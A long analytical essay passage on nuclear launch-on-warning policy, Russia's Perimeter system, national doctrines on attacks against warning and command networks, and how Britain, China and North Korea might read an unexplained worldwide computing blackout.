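In 2015 a commission led by General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, proposed that the United States and Russia give up launch on warning immediately. According to Global Zero's summary of the plan, *Hair-Trigger Alert*, each country would also take 20 percent of its nuclear forces off launch-ready alert within a year. Global Zero, which Blair co-founded, convened the commission and campaigns to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Deaile and Mauroni (2015), in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, dismissed the plan as a step toward complete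 disarmament. They objected to measures such as removing warheads from missiles, or locking the missiles so nobody could launch them within 72 hours, and thought the commission had overlooked the strategic value of forces on alert.

### The case against it

Blair described launch under attack as "going to war by checklist". He thought the procedures for responding to incoming missiles were so fully scripted that they left little room for human or technical error, and that Russian leaders faced similar pressure. Lewis doubted that the phrase "hair trigger" was helpful but agreed that people might perform badly under such stress.

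The Simons Foundation's *Former Commander of U.S. Nuclear Forces and International Military Experts* sets out a longer list of the worries of Cartwright's commission, including computer error, false warning of a missile attack and rushed decisions. NTI makes a similar case for ending high alert, based partly on the claim that Russia and the United States were working together and that a surprise attack by either was "virtually unthinkable". That part of its case is now dated. The risk of a false report exists even when relations are good, but a false report is more dangerous when they are bad, because leaders are readier to believe it.

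Critics also ask what a president would lose by waiting. VICE News counted 416 Minuteman missiles on alert in 2017, each with one warhead, which is little more than a quarter of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed. An attack that destroyed every silo would still leave the submarines at sea, and their missiles would not have to be launched right away.

A rough calculation shows how sure a president should be of an attack before launching. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, and suppose that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 50 times as bad as losing the use of the silo missiles in a real attack. Launching at once is then the better choice only if *p* > 50 × (1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 98 percent. The factor of 50 is invented, and many people would make it much larger. Three working satellites and a radar that all show incoming missiles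 might make a president 98 percent sure, but a blank screen could hardly do so, even in a crisis.

A defender could reply that the calculation starts too late, because the option deters a rival before any war by persuading it that a first strike would fail. A president known to demand near certainty before launching might not persuade anyone. This is the defenders' strongest point, but the policy that deters best in peacetime may be a terrible one to carry out on doubtful evidence. Keeping the option while never depending on it is an attempt to preserve deterrence without that risk, and it works as long as the president feels free to wait.

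Losing the warning system would remove much of the option to launch under attack. A president without sensors could launch without knowing whether an attack was under way, or wait, and his willingness to wait would depend largely on whether he trusted the links to his submarines. That supports Odom's 1980 case for communications that can survive an attack, whether or not the missiles are taken off alert.

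### What Washington has threatened

In its 2018 posture review, the first Trump administration reserved the right to consider using nuclear weapons in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* quotes the review's examples, which include attacks on civilians and infrastructure, and attacks on U.S. or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning ...".

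Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary, called the wording "stabilizing" and said it would lower the risk of anyone using nuclear weapons. His colleague John Rood would not say what sort of cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018).

Perkovich (2018), in *Really?*, had criticized a leaked draft a few weeks earlier. He recalled that Russian attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for up to six hours in December 2015. Even if all of Ukraine had lost power for weeks, he argued, no sane adviser would have told a nuclear-armed Ukraine to bomb Russia and invite a nuclear reply. He also thought that the United States, with its stronger conventional and cyber forces, had more to lose than its rivals if other countries lowered their thresholds for nuclear use. These arguments are convincing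 for power grids and water systems but weaker for the warning network, because an attacker who blinds it may be about to do something much worse.

The Biden administration's 2022 review kept the possibility of a nuclear response but limited it to a "narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The phrase does not mention command or warning systems, so a rival would have to guess whether an attack on them would qualify.

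The second Trump administration decided against a formal posture review and began a narrower "nuclear strategy review". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators in March 2026 that he thought the first Trump administration's declared policy was "very good" (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August, Colby and the head of Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, previewed the results, which focus on weapons for limited use, and confirmed that declared policy would not change (Liang 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* finds the National Defense Strategy, published earlier in 2026, light on nuclear details, although the strategy includes a promise that the country will never be "left vulnerable to nuclear blackmail".

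At the end of 2026, the United States still says it might answer a sufficiently grave non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The threat concerns what could happen after officials have identified an attack and who carried it out. It sets no standard of proof and gives no guidance to an officer whose screens have gone blank for unknown reasons. The investigators at Warren checked the silos and looked for a fault, and nothing in the 2018 or 2022 wording would have required them to do otherwise.

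Matteucci (2021), in *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, argues that the threat may deter a severe and openly hostile attack but is too blunt for ambiguous ones. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but a hacker may hide both his identity and the attack itself. She recommends that the military plan as though it cannot identify an attacker quickly, assume that some intrusions will succeed, and build systems that keep working anyway. Her advice applies equally to accidents, because a system that survives sabotage will usually survive a faulty circuit card.

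If the threat works, it should also make officers less suspicious of an unexplained failure. Suppose that without the threat, nine out of ten serious failures are accidents and one is an attack. If the threat deters nine out of ten attackers, there are 90 accidents for every attack, and the chance that a given failure is hostile falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 91. An officer who believes that adversaries know how the United States would respond should therefore conclude that they probably didn't cause the failure. In practice the policy could make officers more suspicious, because it makes everyone think of a strategic attack on the warning system.

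The threat could also affect rivals. If American warning systems failed by accident, Russian or Chinese leaders who remembered the threat might expect Washington to blame them. They could raise their own forces' readiness as a precaution, and American officers who still had working sensors would see this.

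## Russia: the Perimeter system and the doctrine on attacks against command

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, to send out launch orders after an attack had killed its leaders. Because of this system, lost contact with headquarters may be one of several conditions for a launch in Russia, whereas American missile crews are not allowed to treat it as permission to launch.

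Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from four people. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who helped build it, described it to Thompson for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). Bruce Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, and the journalist David Hoffman wrote about it in a book on the end of the arms race. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has compared memoirs, interviews and Soviet documents. Their accounts broadly agree but differ on how much the system does without people.

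### The ordinary route to a launch

Perimeter is a backup to the usual launch procedure. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Soviet missiles in peacetime were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels that would carry the order. After a warning, the duty officer at the General Staff, the military's central command, would set up a conference call that is thought to have included the general secretary of the Communist Party (the country's leader), the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could send the preliminary command from portable terminals. Podvig thinks they might have done so fairly readily, because the command did not itself launch anything.

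The General Staff would then have waited for proof, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could have decided not to retaliate, and they might have treated a single explosion as an accident. Soviet planners had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it, because they expected enough missiles to survive an attack and because their radars, all on home territory, would have detected incoming warheads too late to leave much time for a decision. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to fire while an attack was still going on, but the order would still have come after the first explosions.

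*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, puts more weight on launch on warning. According to the chapter, the leader could not order a launch until the warning network had sent a "missile attack" signal, which normally required satellites to detect the launches and radars to confirm them. To strike first, the leader and the defense minister would have had to tell the central command post to generate the signal by hand. The two accounts differ on how long Soviet leaders planned to wait. The later one is probably the better guide because it draws on documents and interviews that came out after the earlier one.

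In both accounts, a computing failure on an ordinary day would make a Russian launch harder. Failed warning computers would send no "missile attack" signal, and missiles that had not received the preliminary command could not fire. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* describes faults that periodically put the Russian command system into a neutral mode in which it could not send orders. Other countries might find this reassuring, but a Russian general would see a country unable to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter to address that fear.

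### Perimeter's conditions

In Thompson's account, a high official switches the system on in a crisis. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detects them, it checks for a working link to the General Staff's war room. If the link works and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone in authority is still alive. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to the people on duty in a protected bunker.

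If they decide to launch, command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order and release codes over the missile fields. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says the broadcast lasts 20 to 50 minutes and that silo missiles could launch without any action by their own crews.

American intelligence watched a test of Perimeter on 13 November 1984 but at first mistook its two launches, 40 minutes apart, for routine tests. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) explains that a simulated war room in Leningrad sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed the launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

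The accounts differ on who must be silent for the condition to be met. Thompson refers to the General Staff, the 2001 chapter to the supreme commander, and Podvig to both the leadership and the General Staff's central post. This could matter a great deal in a partial blackout. If the president's telephone failed but the General Staff could still reach the bunker, only the 2001 chapter's condition would be met.

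| Condition | Would a computing failure alone meet it? |
|---|---|
| Leaders have activated the system or given authority in advance | No, though they might do so out of alarm at the failure |
| Sensors show nuclear explosions on Russian territory | No, unless the sensors give false readings |
| The bunker has lost contact with the leadership and General Staff | Quite possibly |
| The crew decides to launch | No |

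Barrett's RAND analysis, *False Alarms, True Dangers*, examines the same problem with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce an accident. In his diagram, a communications failure leads to a launch only if Perimeter is active, something resembling a nuclear explosion occurs at about the same time, and the operator lets the launch go ahead.

A meteor could cause the apparent explosion. Barrett cites a worldwide average of eight asteroid explosions a year with the energy of at least 1,000 tons of TNT. If they are spread evenly over the Earth, one should happen within 500 kilometers of Moscow about every 80 years. The chance of one on the day of a blackout is then about 1 in 30,000, and many would explode too high to shake the ground much.

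The conditions protect best when they fail independently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Perimeter is on and, on a given day, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing contact and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false sign of an explosion. Suppose also that a crew faced with both would launch half the time. If these failures are independent, the chance of a mistaken launch that day is 1 in 20 million. A computing failure that is certain to cut contact raises it to 1 in 20,000. If the same failure also disturbs the sensors, so that they give a false sign 1 time in 100, the chance rises to 1 in 200. A power failure caused false signs of this kind in 1965, when it turned American bomb alarms red.

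### How automatic it is, and whether it still works

Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". In his description, the equipment detects the loss of contact and the explosions, then forms and transmits the order. But Yarynich insisted to Thompson that people had the choice. If there were explosions and all communications had failed, he said, the crew "can—I would like to underline can—launch."

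Part of this disagreement comes from confusing the decision to fire the command rockets with the steps that follow. Once the rockets are in the air, the remaining steps could be almost entirely automatic, as Blair wrote, even if a person had decided to fire them. The rest of the disagreement concerns the original plan for Perimeter, which the Soviet leadership considered and rejected. Under that plan, an activated Perimeter would have launched its rockets unless somebody sent an order to stop within a set time. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reports that officials worried they might be unable to stop it.

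Podvig found Soviet documents about a 1980s proposal to turn on an automatic mode in a dangerous period and tell the adversary. The proposal had too little support, and the system never operated that way. Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, writes that the Soviets had second thoughts about full automation and settled on a semi-automatic system, with three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground. The evidence that people would make the launch decision is therefore fairly good. How much freedom the crew would have is unknown, and they would be poorly placed to use it. The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman* quotes Hoffman's description of them as "relatively junior duty officers". When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

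Less is known about Perimeter's present condition. In 2001 it was in use as a reserve channel, with rockets converted from mobile SS-25 missiles. By 2009 Podvig considered it "just another cog in the machine", while Blair thought its survival showed how little either country had relaxed. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in November 2018 that the system had been modernized, according to an Interfax report translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized*. It is reasonable to assume that Russia can still send orders by rocket, but much harder to establish whether a bunker crew would still receive authority under the old conditions.

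### A reason to wait, and a new way to go wrong

Perimeter's defenders see it as a way to restrain Soviet leaders. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists." After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first impact. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might have fired on a doubtful signal. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the signal was false, no explosions would follow and he could switch it off.

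This is a good argument, and it applies to a blackout as well as to a false alarm. It also explains why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The system could reassure Soviet generals without Washington knowing about it, whereas secrecy would have made no sense if its only purpose were to frighten Americans. Barrett notes that some Western analysts, including Blair, thought Perimeter could be less dangerous than launch on warning.

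But switching Perimeter on also removes protections. Launch authority moves from a few senior leaders with many sources of information to an isolated crew with almost none. Barrett imagines terrorists setting off nuclear weapons near Washington and then near Moscow during a crisis. The bunker crew detects the Moscow blast and loses its communication links. The officer doesn't know about the Washington bomb, which would suggest that a third party was responsible, and has to decide within the hour whether to launch, with no further information.

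A computing failure would take away the most useful check a crew could make, a telephone call to somebody above ground. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that systems built on fixed rules often perform poorly in situations their designers did not expect. Perimeter's designers assumed that a dead line to the General Staff, together with an explosion, meant that the General Staff was dead. A worldwide network failure would make that inference unreliable, because it could cut the line while the General Staff was still alive.

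Leaders might also activate such a system to make a threat more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, presented British members of parliament and samples of the British public with an imagined crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. They found some evidence, though inconsistent, that nuclear threats backed by automation seemed more credible or effective than threats that people would have to carry out. The public, but not the politicians, also thought such threats were more likely to cause accidental nuclear use. A government persuaded that automation made its threats more credible would turn on its system during a crisis, the worst time for a network failure.

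Perimeter probably makes leaders calmer about a warning they cannot confirm if they would otherwise fire at once. If they would have waited anyway because they trusted their submarines and mobile missiles to survive, activating Perimeter adds danger and gains them little.

### Satellites, radars and the gaps between them

Russia's warning network has had gaps for much of its history. The satellites described in the 2001 chapter could detect launches from American territory and some parts of the oceans. A warning of a missile from anywhere else would depend on radar alone, so operators might apply stricter criteria and track the target for longer, leaving even less time for a decision.

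By Barrett's account, Russia once kept three or more early-warning satellites in elongated orbits and one in a fixed position above the equator, so that at least one could always see the American missile fields. In November 2015 it had only one working satellite in an elongated orbit and none above the equator. That same month it launched the first of a new type, and by the end of 2022 it had launched six, though some may have stopped working. It has also built new radars, called Voronezh, around its borders.

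Losing an early-warning satellite matters little to leaders who plan to wait for explosions before launching, but those who plan to launch on warning lose their first notice of an attack and one of their two independent kinds of evidence. They also lose the reassurance of a working satellite that detects no missiles, which is what they would most want in an unexplained blackout. Barrett warns that knowing about a gap in warning won't necessarily make leaders more cautious. If they fear that their missiles won't survive, they may keep the option of launching early and use it with worse information.

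He gives the example of a lone satellite that detects flares near American missile fields before orbital debris destroys it. Operators would have to decide whether the flares were missiles and whether somebody had destroyed the satellite to hide them. Either event alone would be fairly easy to explain.

Russian officers also have a reason to connect a computing failure with an attack. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked on Russian radar like a missile launched from a submarine. The alarm reached a surprisingly high level, which Barrett attributes to fear of an electromagnetic pulse, since even a single missile could cause one. An officer who had trained for such a pulse would quickly think of one if computers failed across the country.

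Barrett suggests letting Russia put launch sensors on or near American missile silos. They could show directly that no missiles had left the silos, even with no satellites overhead. But they would not detect submarine launches, and they would need a communications link that survived the failure.

### What the doctrine threatens

Russian doctrine has warned against attacks on the early-warning system since 1993. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* interprets the 1993 text as allowing a nuclear first strike in response to an attack on key warning or command sites. But the sentence it cites states only that deliberate threats to nuclear forces, the warning system and certain other sites could make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear, which could be a prediction rather than a decision to respond that way.

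In June 2020, Vladimir Putin approved a document on nuclear deterrence that listed the conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. He approved a revised list in November 2024.

| Subject | June 2020 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Reliable data on ballistic missiles launched at Russia or its allies | Adds reliable data on a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones crossing the border |
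| Attacks on command | An adversary's action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt the nuclear forces' response | The same in substance |
| Conventional attack | Aggression that threatens the existence of the state | Aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus |

The revision loosened the conditions around the clause on command but did not change the clause itself, which was already broad. The Russian word for the adversary's "action", *vozdeystvie*, can cover any kind of effect on a site, so sabotage or a cyberattack could qualify as well as a bomb.

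A worldwide computing failure might disrupt the nuclear forces' response even if nobody caused it. The clause on attacks against command would not apply then, because it requires an adversary. But it sets no standard for deciding that an adversary was responsible, whereas the conditions about missiles and aircraft require "reliable data". If the warning network had failed, leaders would have no reliable data about launches, and the clause on command would be the easiest for a frightened adviser to cite.

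The list describes when nuclear use is possible but does not oblige a president to order it. Podvig takes a similar view of the wording on launch data. That wording clearly allows launch on warning, but the government may have included it to keep attackers uncertain, and the older reasons for waiting have not changed.

### The strikes of 2024 and 2025

Ukraine has partly tested this doctrine. On 23 May 2024, drones struck a warning station near Armavir in southern Russia and damaged at least one of its radar buildings. A few days later a drone attacked another warning radar near Orsk, well over 1,000 kilometers from the front. American officials told Kyiv they were concerned.

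The strikes met part of the Russian condition, because an adversary had acted against military sites of obvious importance. But both stations face south, away from the American missile fields and the Arctic, and Russia kept its other radars. Losing one would have left a gap in coverage without preventing a nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons. It was holding an exercise with short-range nuclear forces at the time, but had announced it more than two weeks before the first strike.

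On 1 June 2025 Ukraine destroyed or damaged Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. It launched more than 100 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those. The Russian defense ministry called the operation terrorism, but Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the next day. Putin told President Trump that Russia would have to respond, and within the week it responded with a large conventional missile and drone attack on Ukraine.

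Bombers are also the part of the arsenal whose loss in a surprise attack would hurt Russia least. Podvig found no sign that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard, and retaliation relies mainly on missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines. The attack humiliated Russia but did not put its nuclear response in doubt.

Moscow's restraint after Ukraine's attacks is good evidence that damage to a warning radar or a nuclear bomber does not automatically bring a nuclear reply, even during a war and even when the doctrine's wording would let the president order one. But it is weak evidence of how Russia would react to an unexplained failure, because Russian leaders knew who had attacked them, roughly what had been damaged and why. Their remaining sensors and communications worked, so they could also see that no missiles were coming. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow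 up with, and Russia could punish it by conventional means.

In a war, officers can attribute damage to a known enemy when it might otherwise look like the start of an American strike. But they could not attribute the simultaneous loss of satellites, telephones and power across Russia to drones, so they would have to look for another cause.

Russian leaders might still suspect Ukraine of a cyberattack, which would be less frightening than an American first strike if they could distinguish the two. The 2024 doctrine makes that harder because it treats aggression by a non-nuclear country with the support of a nuclear one as a joint attack by both. A Russian leader who blamed Kyiv for the computing failure could therefore end up blaming Washington too.

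## Britain, China, North Korea, India and Pakistan: what each does when command is cut

If Perimeter were active, a Russian crew that had lost contact with Moscow could check sensors that detect nuclear explosions. A British submarine captain in the same position would have radio receivers and a sealed letter from the prime minister. Countries with smaller arsenals generally have fewer ways than the United States or Russia to find out why a network has gone silent, so their forces depend more on instructions given in advance.

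### Britain and France

Britain gets warning data from American satellites and hosts the radar at Fylingdales, one of the three stations that solar noise jammed in 1967. It has little need to act on a warning, though, because four Vanguard-class submarines carry all its nuclear missiles and at least one is always on patrol. The government describes the missiles as normally at several days' notice to fire. An attacker could destroy London without touching the submarine on patrol, but Britain worries that nobody would be left to give it an order.

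Every new British prime minister writes letters of last resort, one for the captain of each submarine. The navy keeps each letter in a safe inside another safe and destroys it unread when the prime minister leaves office, according to The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews*. The letter applies only if a nuclear strike has killed both the prime minister and a chosen deputy. When the naval blog Naval Gazing (2026) covered the subject in July, Andy Burnham was about to replace Keir Starmer's letters, so the current ones should be his.

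Pollock's *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack* summarizes a 2002 book review that lists four possible instructions to the captain: put himself under American command or sail to Australia, if those countries still exist, attack Moscow, or use his own judgment. The list is hard to check because the Ministry of Defence said in reply to a freedom of information request in 2026 that it held no documents on the options, as Pashby reported in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said he would have decided not to retaliate had the choice come to him, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008). Some prime ministers may well have written letters that order no attack.

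The rule for when a captain may open the letter matters more in a blackout. According to *Letters of last resort* on Kris Yotam's wiki, in 1983 the captain of a submarine carrying Polaris missiles, the predecessors of today's Trident, could open his instructions if Britain had clearly suffered a nuclear strike, or if he had heard nothing from the navy for four hours. If that summary is accurate, four hours of silence was enough, even without any sign of an explosion. A general computing failure could easily last four hours, but it would also have to stop the very-low-frequency transmitters that reach submerged submarines. These transmitters are simple by modern standards and probably have backup power.

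Nobody has published the current rule, but accounts of it describe a longer process. The captain can only listen, because a transmission could reveal his position to enemy submarines. The best-known check is whether he can pick up *Today*, the morning news program on BBC Radio 4. Business Insider reports that Peter Hennessy, a historian whom the navy allowed to watch a launch drill at sea, called the program's absence for a few days "the ultimate test". A passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2007) puts this check among the very last tests, which the captain makes over several days.

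Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004 when Radio 4 was off the air for 15 minutes. This seems inconsistent with a test that takes days. A crew might have noticed the gap and sensibly tried other stations, but that is far from preparing to fire. Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse* (2023) casts doubt on the whole story because a storm, a power failure, poor reception or a broken receiver could also cause silence. Those possibilities are a good reason not to rely on the radio alone, but the article accepts that civilian broadcasts could be one source among many.

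The BBC also shut down Radio 4's long-wave service, the most suitable transmitter for the test, a few weeks before Naval Gazing's article. Its author did not know what the navy listens to now, but guessed that it was a basic satellite internet service. If he is right, crews now rely on a service that probably wouldn't survive a computing failure, though the long-wave broadcast might have.

A captain who hears nothing on several channels could easily make the mistake that SAC's officers made in 1961, because one worldwide failure could silence all of them. Waiting several days helps only if a harmless failure would have ended by then. Suppose there is an even chance each day that some station within range returns to the air. Only 1 harmless failure in 32 would then last five silent days, and the captain would have good reason to fear the worst. But if repairs were so slow that the daily chance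 was 5 percent, 77 percent of harmless failures would last that long, and five days of silence would mean very little. (Both daily figures are invented.)

He could learn more from distant radio stations. After a nuclear attack on Britain, broadcasters in South America or southern Africa would probably still be on the air and reporting it. Most imaginable nuclear wars would leave some of these stations working, so if they were silent too, he might begin to suspect another cause.

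Opening the letter would not by itself launch a missile. According to Naval Gazing, a launch needs several officers working together, and other crew members would almost certainly interfere if there had been no proper order or confirmation that the letter was needed. But the crew does not physically need a code from London to launch, so the safeguards are people and procedures. Officers who opened the letter during a blackout would be reading instructions that the prime minister had written for a different event. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The bomber will always get through* (2024) describes the letters as far less important than their legend suggests, which is probably true in any crisis where someone in London can still reach a transmitter.

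France also keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, so it too can wait. Only its president can order nuclear use, and the arrangements in case he dies or disappears are secret.

### China

China promised after its first nuclear test in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and it has repeated the pledge ever since. For decades its forces were consistent with that pledge. It had few long-range missiles, stored most warheads separately from them, and expected to absorb an attack before retaliating. A force like that has little reason to act quickly when it loses communications.

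That is now changing, according to the US Department of Defense's December 2025 annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*. California Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes the report's finding that China probably made progress in 2024 toward an "early warning counterstrike" capability. This means detecting an attack and launching in reply "before an enemy first strike can detonate", which is much the same as launch under attack.

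China has most of what it needs for this. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports the Pentagon's judgment that China has probably put solid-fuel missiles in more than 100 silos, very likely for this purpose. China's stockpile stood in the low 600s of warheads through 2024 and is on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. China has also built large warning radars and launched two more warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*. The satellites can detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds, and an alert follows in three to four minutes, according to Erickson (2025).

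An American land-based missile would take about half an hour to arrive, so China's leaders would have some 26 minutes after a satellite alert, minus the time the silo crews need. Radar alone would give them about 12 minutes if it could detect a warhead 5,000 kilometers away, moving at 7 kilometers a second. Without the satellites, they would lose more than half of their time and one of the two kinds of evidence they would want. Missiles from a submarine in the western Pacific would leave less time with or without the satellites.

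Chinese strategists have long worried that American nuclear and precision conventional weapons could destroy most of China's missiles and that missile defenses could stop the rest. The silos make this worse in one way, since an attacker knows where they are, but China also has missiles on trucks and in submarines that could retaliate later. Its published military texts reserve the launch decision for the top leadership, and there is no public evidence of predelegation. On that basis, a missile brigade that loses contact should wait, though nobody outside China knows whether its wartime orders are different.

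China's no-first-use pledge should make a launch less likely in a blackout, because a loss of computing is not a nuclear attack and China has not publicly threatened nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks on its command network. The pledge helps less if the system falsely reports a nuclear attack. Beijing could regard a counterstrike launched on a correct warning as consistent with the pledge, but if the warning were false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons in the war, and its leaders would learn this only when no warheads arrived.

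#### A warning force without much history

Chinese operators have had little time to learn how their network fails. If a system has run for three years without a total outage, its operators can be 95 percent confident only that such outages happen less than about once a year. After thirty years without one, that limit falls to about once in ten years. (The limit is roughly three divided by the number of years.) If both countries' screens went dead, Chinese officers would therefore have more reason than American officers to suspect an ordinary fault.

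An officer who has never seen a total outage may assume that such outages don't happen. Nobody in the Soviet bunker in 1983 could have recognized that false alarm from experience, but it helped that commanders might not have gone to war on a new system's warning. China's best protection in the next few years would be a similar distrust of its own equipment, but that is hard to maintain in a force meant to respond within minutes.

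Politics could interfere with that distrust. In *Latest Pentagon Report*, Erickson (2026) describes extensive purges of military leaders and continuing investigations across the armed forces and defense industry. Purges can remove the few people who remember earlier faults. They can also make a shift commander reluctant to tell his superiors that an expensive new network has broken down, though this is speculation, since no one has published an account of how a Chinese warning center handled an outage.

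*Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) describes China as adding twenty-first-century technology to a much simpler command system than the American one, with far fewer old parts to work around. Engineers should find it easier to trace a fault in a simpler network, but a recently built network is also more likely to run on the same kinds of software as the systems that have just failed.

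### North Korea

North Korea has no known warning satellites. In *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, South Korean defense researcher Lee Sangkyu calls its early warning weak. North Korea has more to lose in the first minutes than any other nuclear state except perhaps Pakistan, because South Korean missiles are a few minutes away and South Korea openly plans to use them. South Korea's "Kill Chain" concept calls for precision strikes on North Korean launchers if a nuclear attack is imminent, and a companion plan targets North Korea's leadership. The United States and South Korea have rehearsed a strike of this kind in joint exercises.

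North Korea passed a law in September 2022 that covers attacks on its nuclear command system. If the system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", the law requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance" (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

Several other clauses allow North Korea to use nuclear weapons before an attack has happened. Watanabe (2024), in *North Korea's Doctrine of Nuclear Preemption*, translates one as applying when an attack with weapons of mass destruction is judged to have been "launched or drew near". Another covers "a nuclear or non-nuclear attack" on the leadership or the nuclear command organization. Watanabe contrasts this with Russia's 2020 doctrine, which had a similar clause on command but did not extend it to imminent attacks. Because it is very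 difficult to judge that an attack is imminent, he suspects that North Korea mainly wants to frighten South Koreans with the idea that a war could begin with nuclear weapons.

#### Could an outage satisfy the law?

Under a literal reading of the law, an accidental outage would not trigger the automatic strike, because the danger to the command system has to come from an attack by hostile forces. But the law sets no standard of proof, and the clause on attacks that have drawn near depends on somebody's judgment. The word "non-nuclear" is broad enough to include a cyberattack. An official in Pyongyang whose telephones had failed would only have to believe that an enemy was responsible for the law to require a strike.

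North Korea's nuclear forces law also allows nuclear use in a "catastrophic crisis" that threatens the state or the safety of its people. Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy writing in APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, thinks this could include a crisis with purely domestic causes. A long national failure of power and communications might therefore qualify, even without an attacker. North Korea's English version limits the clause to situations where nuclear weapons are the only response, and it is hard to see how a nuclear strike would help restore power. The clause could still matter if hunger or unrest followed and the leadership feared that outsiders would take advantage.

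Specialists disagree about what "automatically" means. Lee compares the clause to Perimeter and thinks North Korea will probably try to build such a system in the long term. He thinks reading predelegation into the law goes too far. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, reads the clause as automation at lower levels of authority and worries that this would make a crisis less stable. The law fits either reading. An automatic system would need sensors that could tell an attack from a fault, which North Korea is unlikely to have. A plan kept in an officer's safe is more plausible at present because it needs only the officer to carry it out.

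#### The 2026 constitution

Article 89 of North Korea's constitution, as revised in March 2026, gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state's nuclear command organization. This wording comes from the comparison of old and new texts in *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026). The South Korean government released a text of the revised constitution in May, and Pyongyang published its own in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*; Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

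Some news coverage confused North Korea's updated constitution with its 2022 law. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution* described a new requirement for an automatic strike, but the words it quoted nearly match those of the 2022 law. The constitution's article on nuclear command lets Kim delegate authority but does not order anyone to fire.

It is also unclear how new the permission is. The Institute for the Study of War calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear authority. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the constitution very probably just publicizes arrangements that have existed for years and were already in the 2022 law. The ruling party's revised charter similarly lets the Politburo, the party's top committee, decide "critical issues" in wartime, according to Ha (2026), in *Korean Peninsula Update, September 9, 2026*. Kim's government evidently wants its own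 officers and its enemies to believe that killing him would not stop nuclear retaliation.

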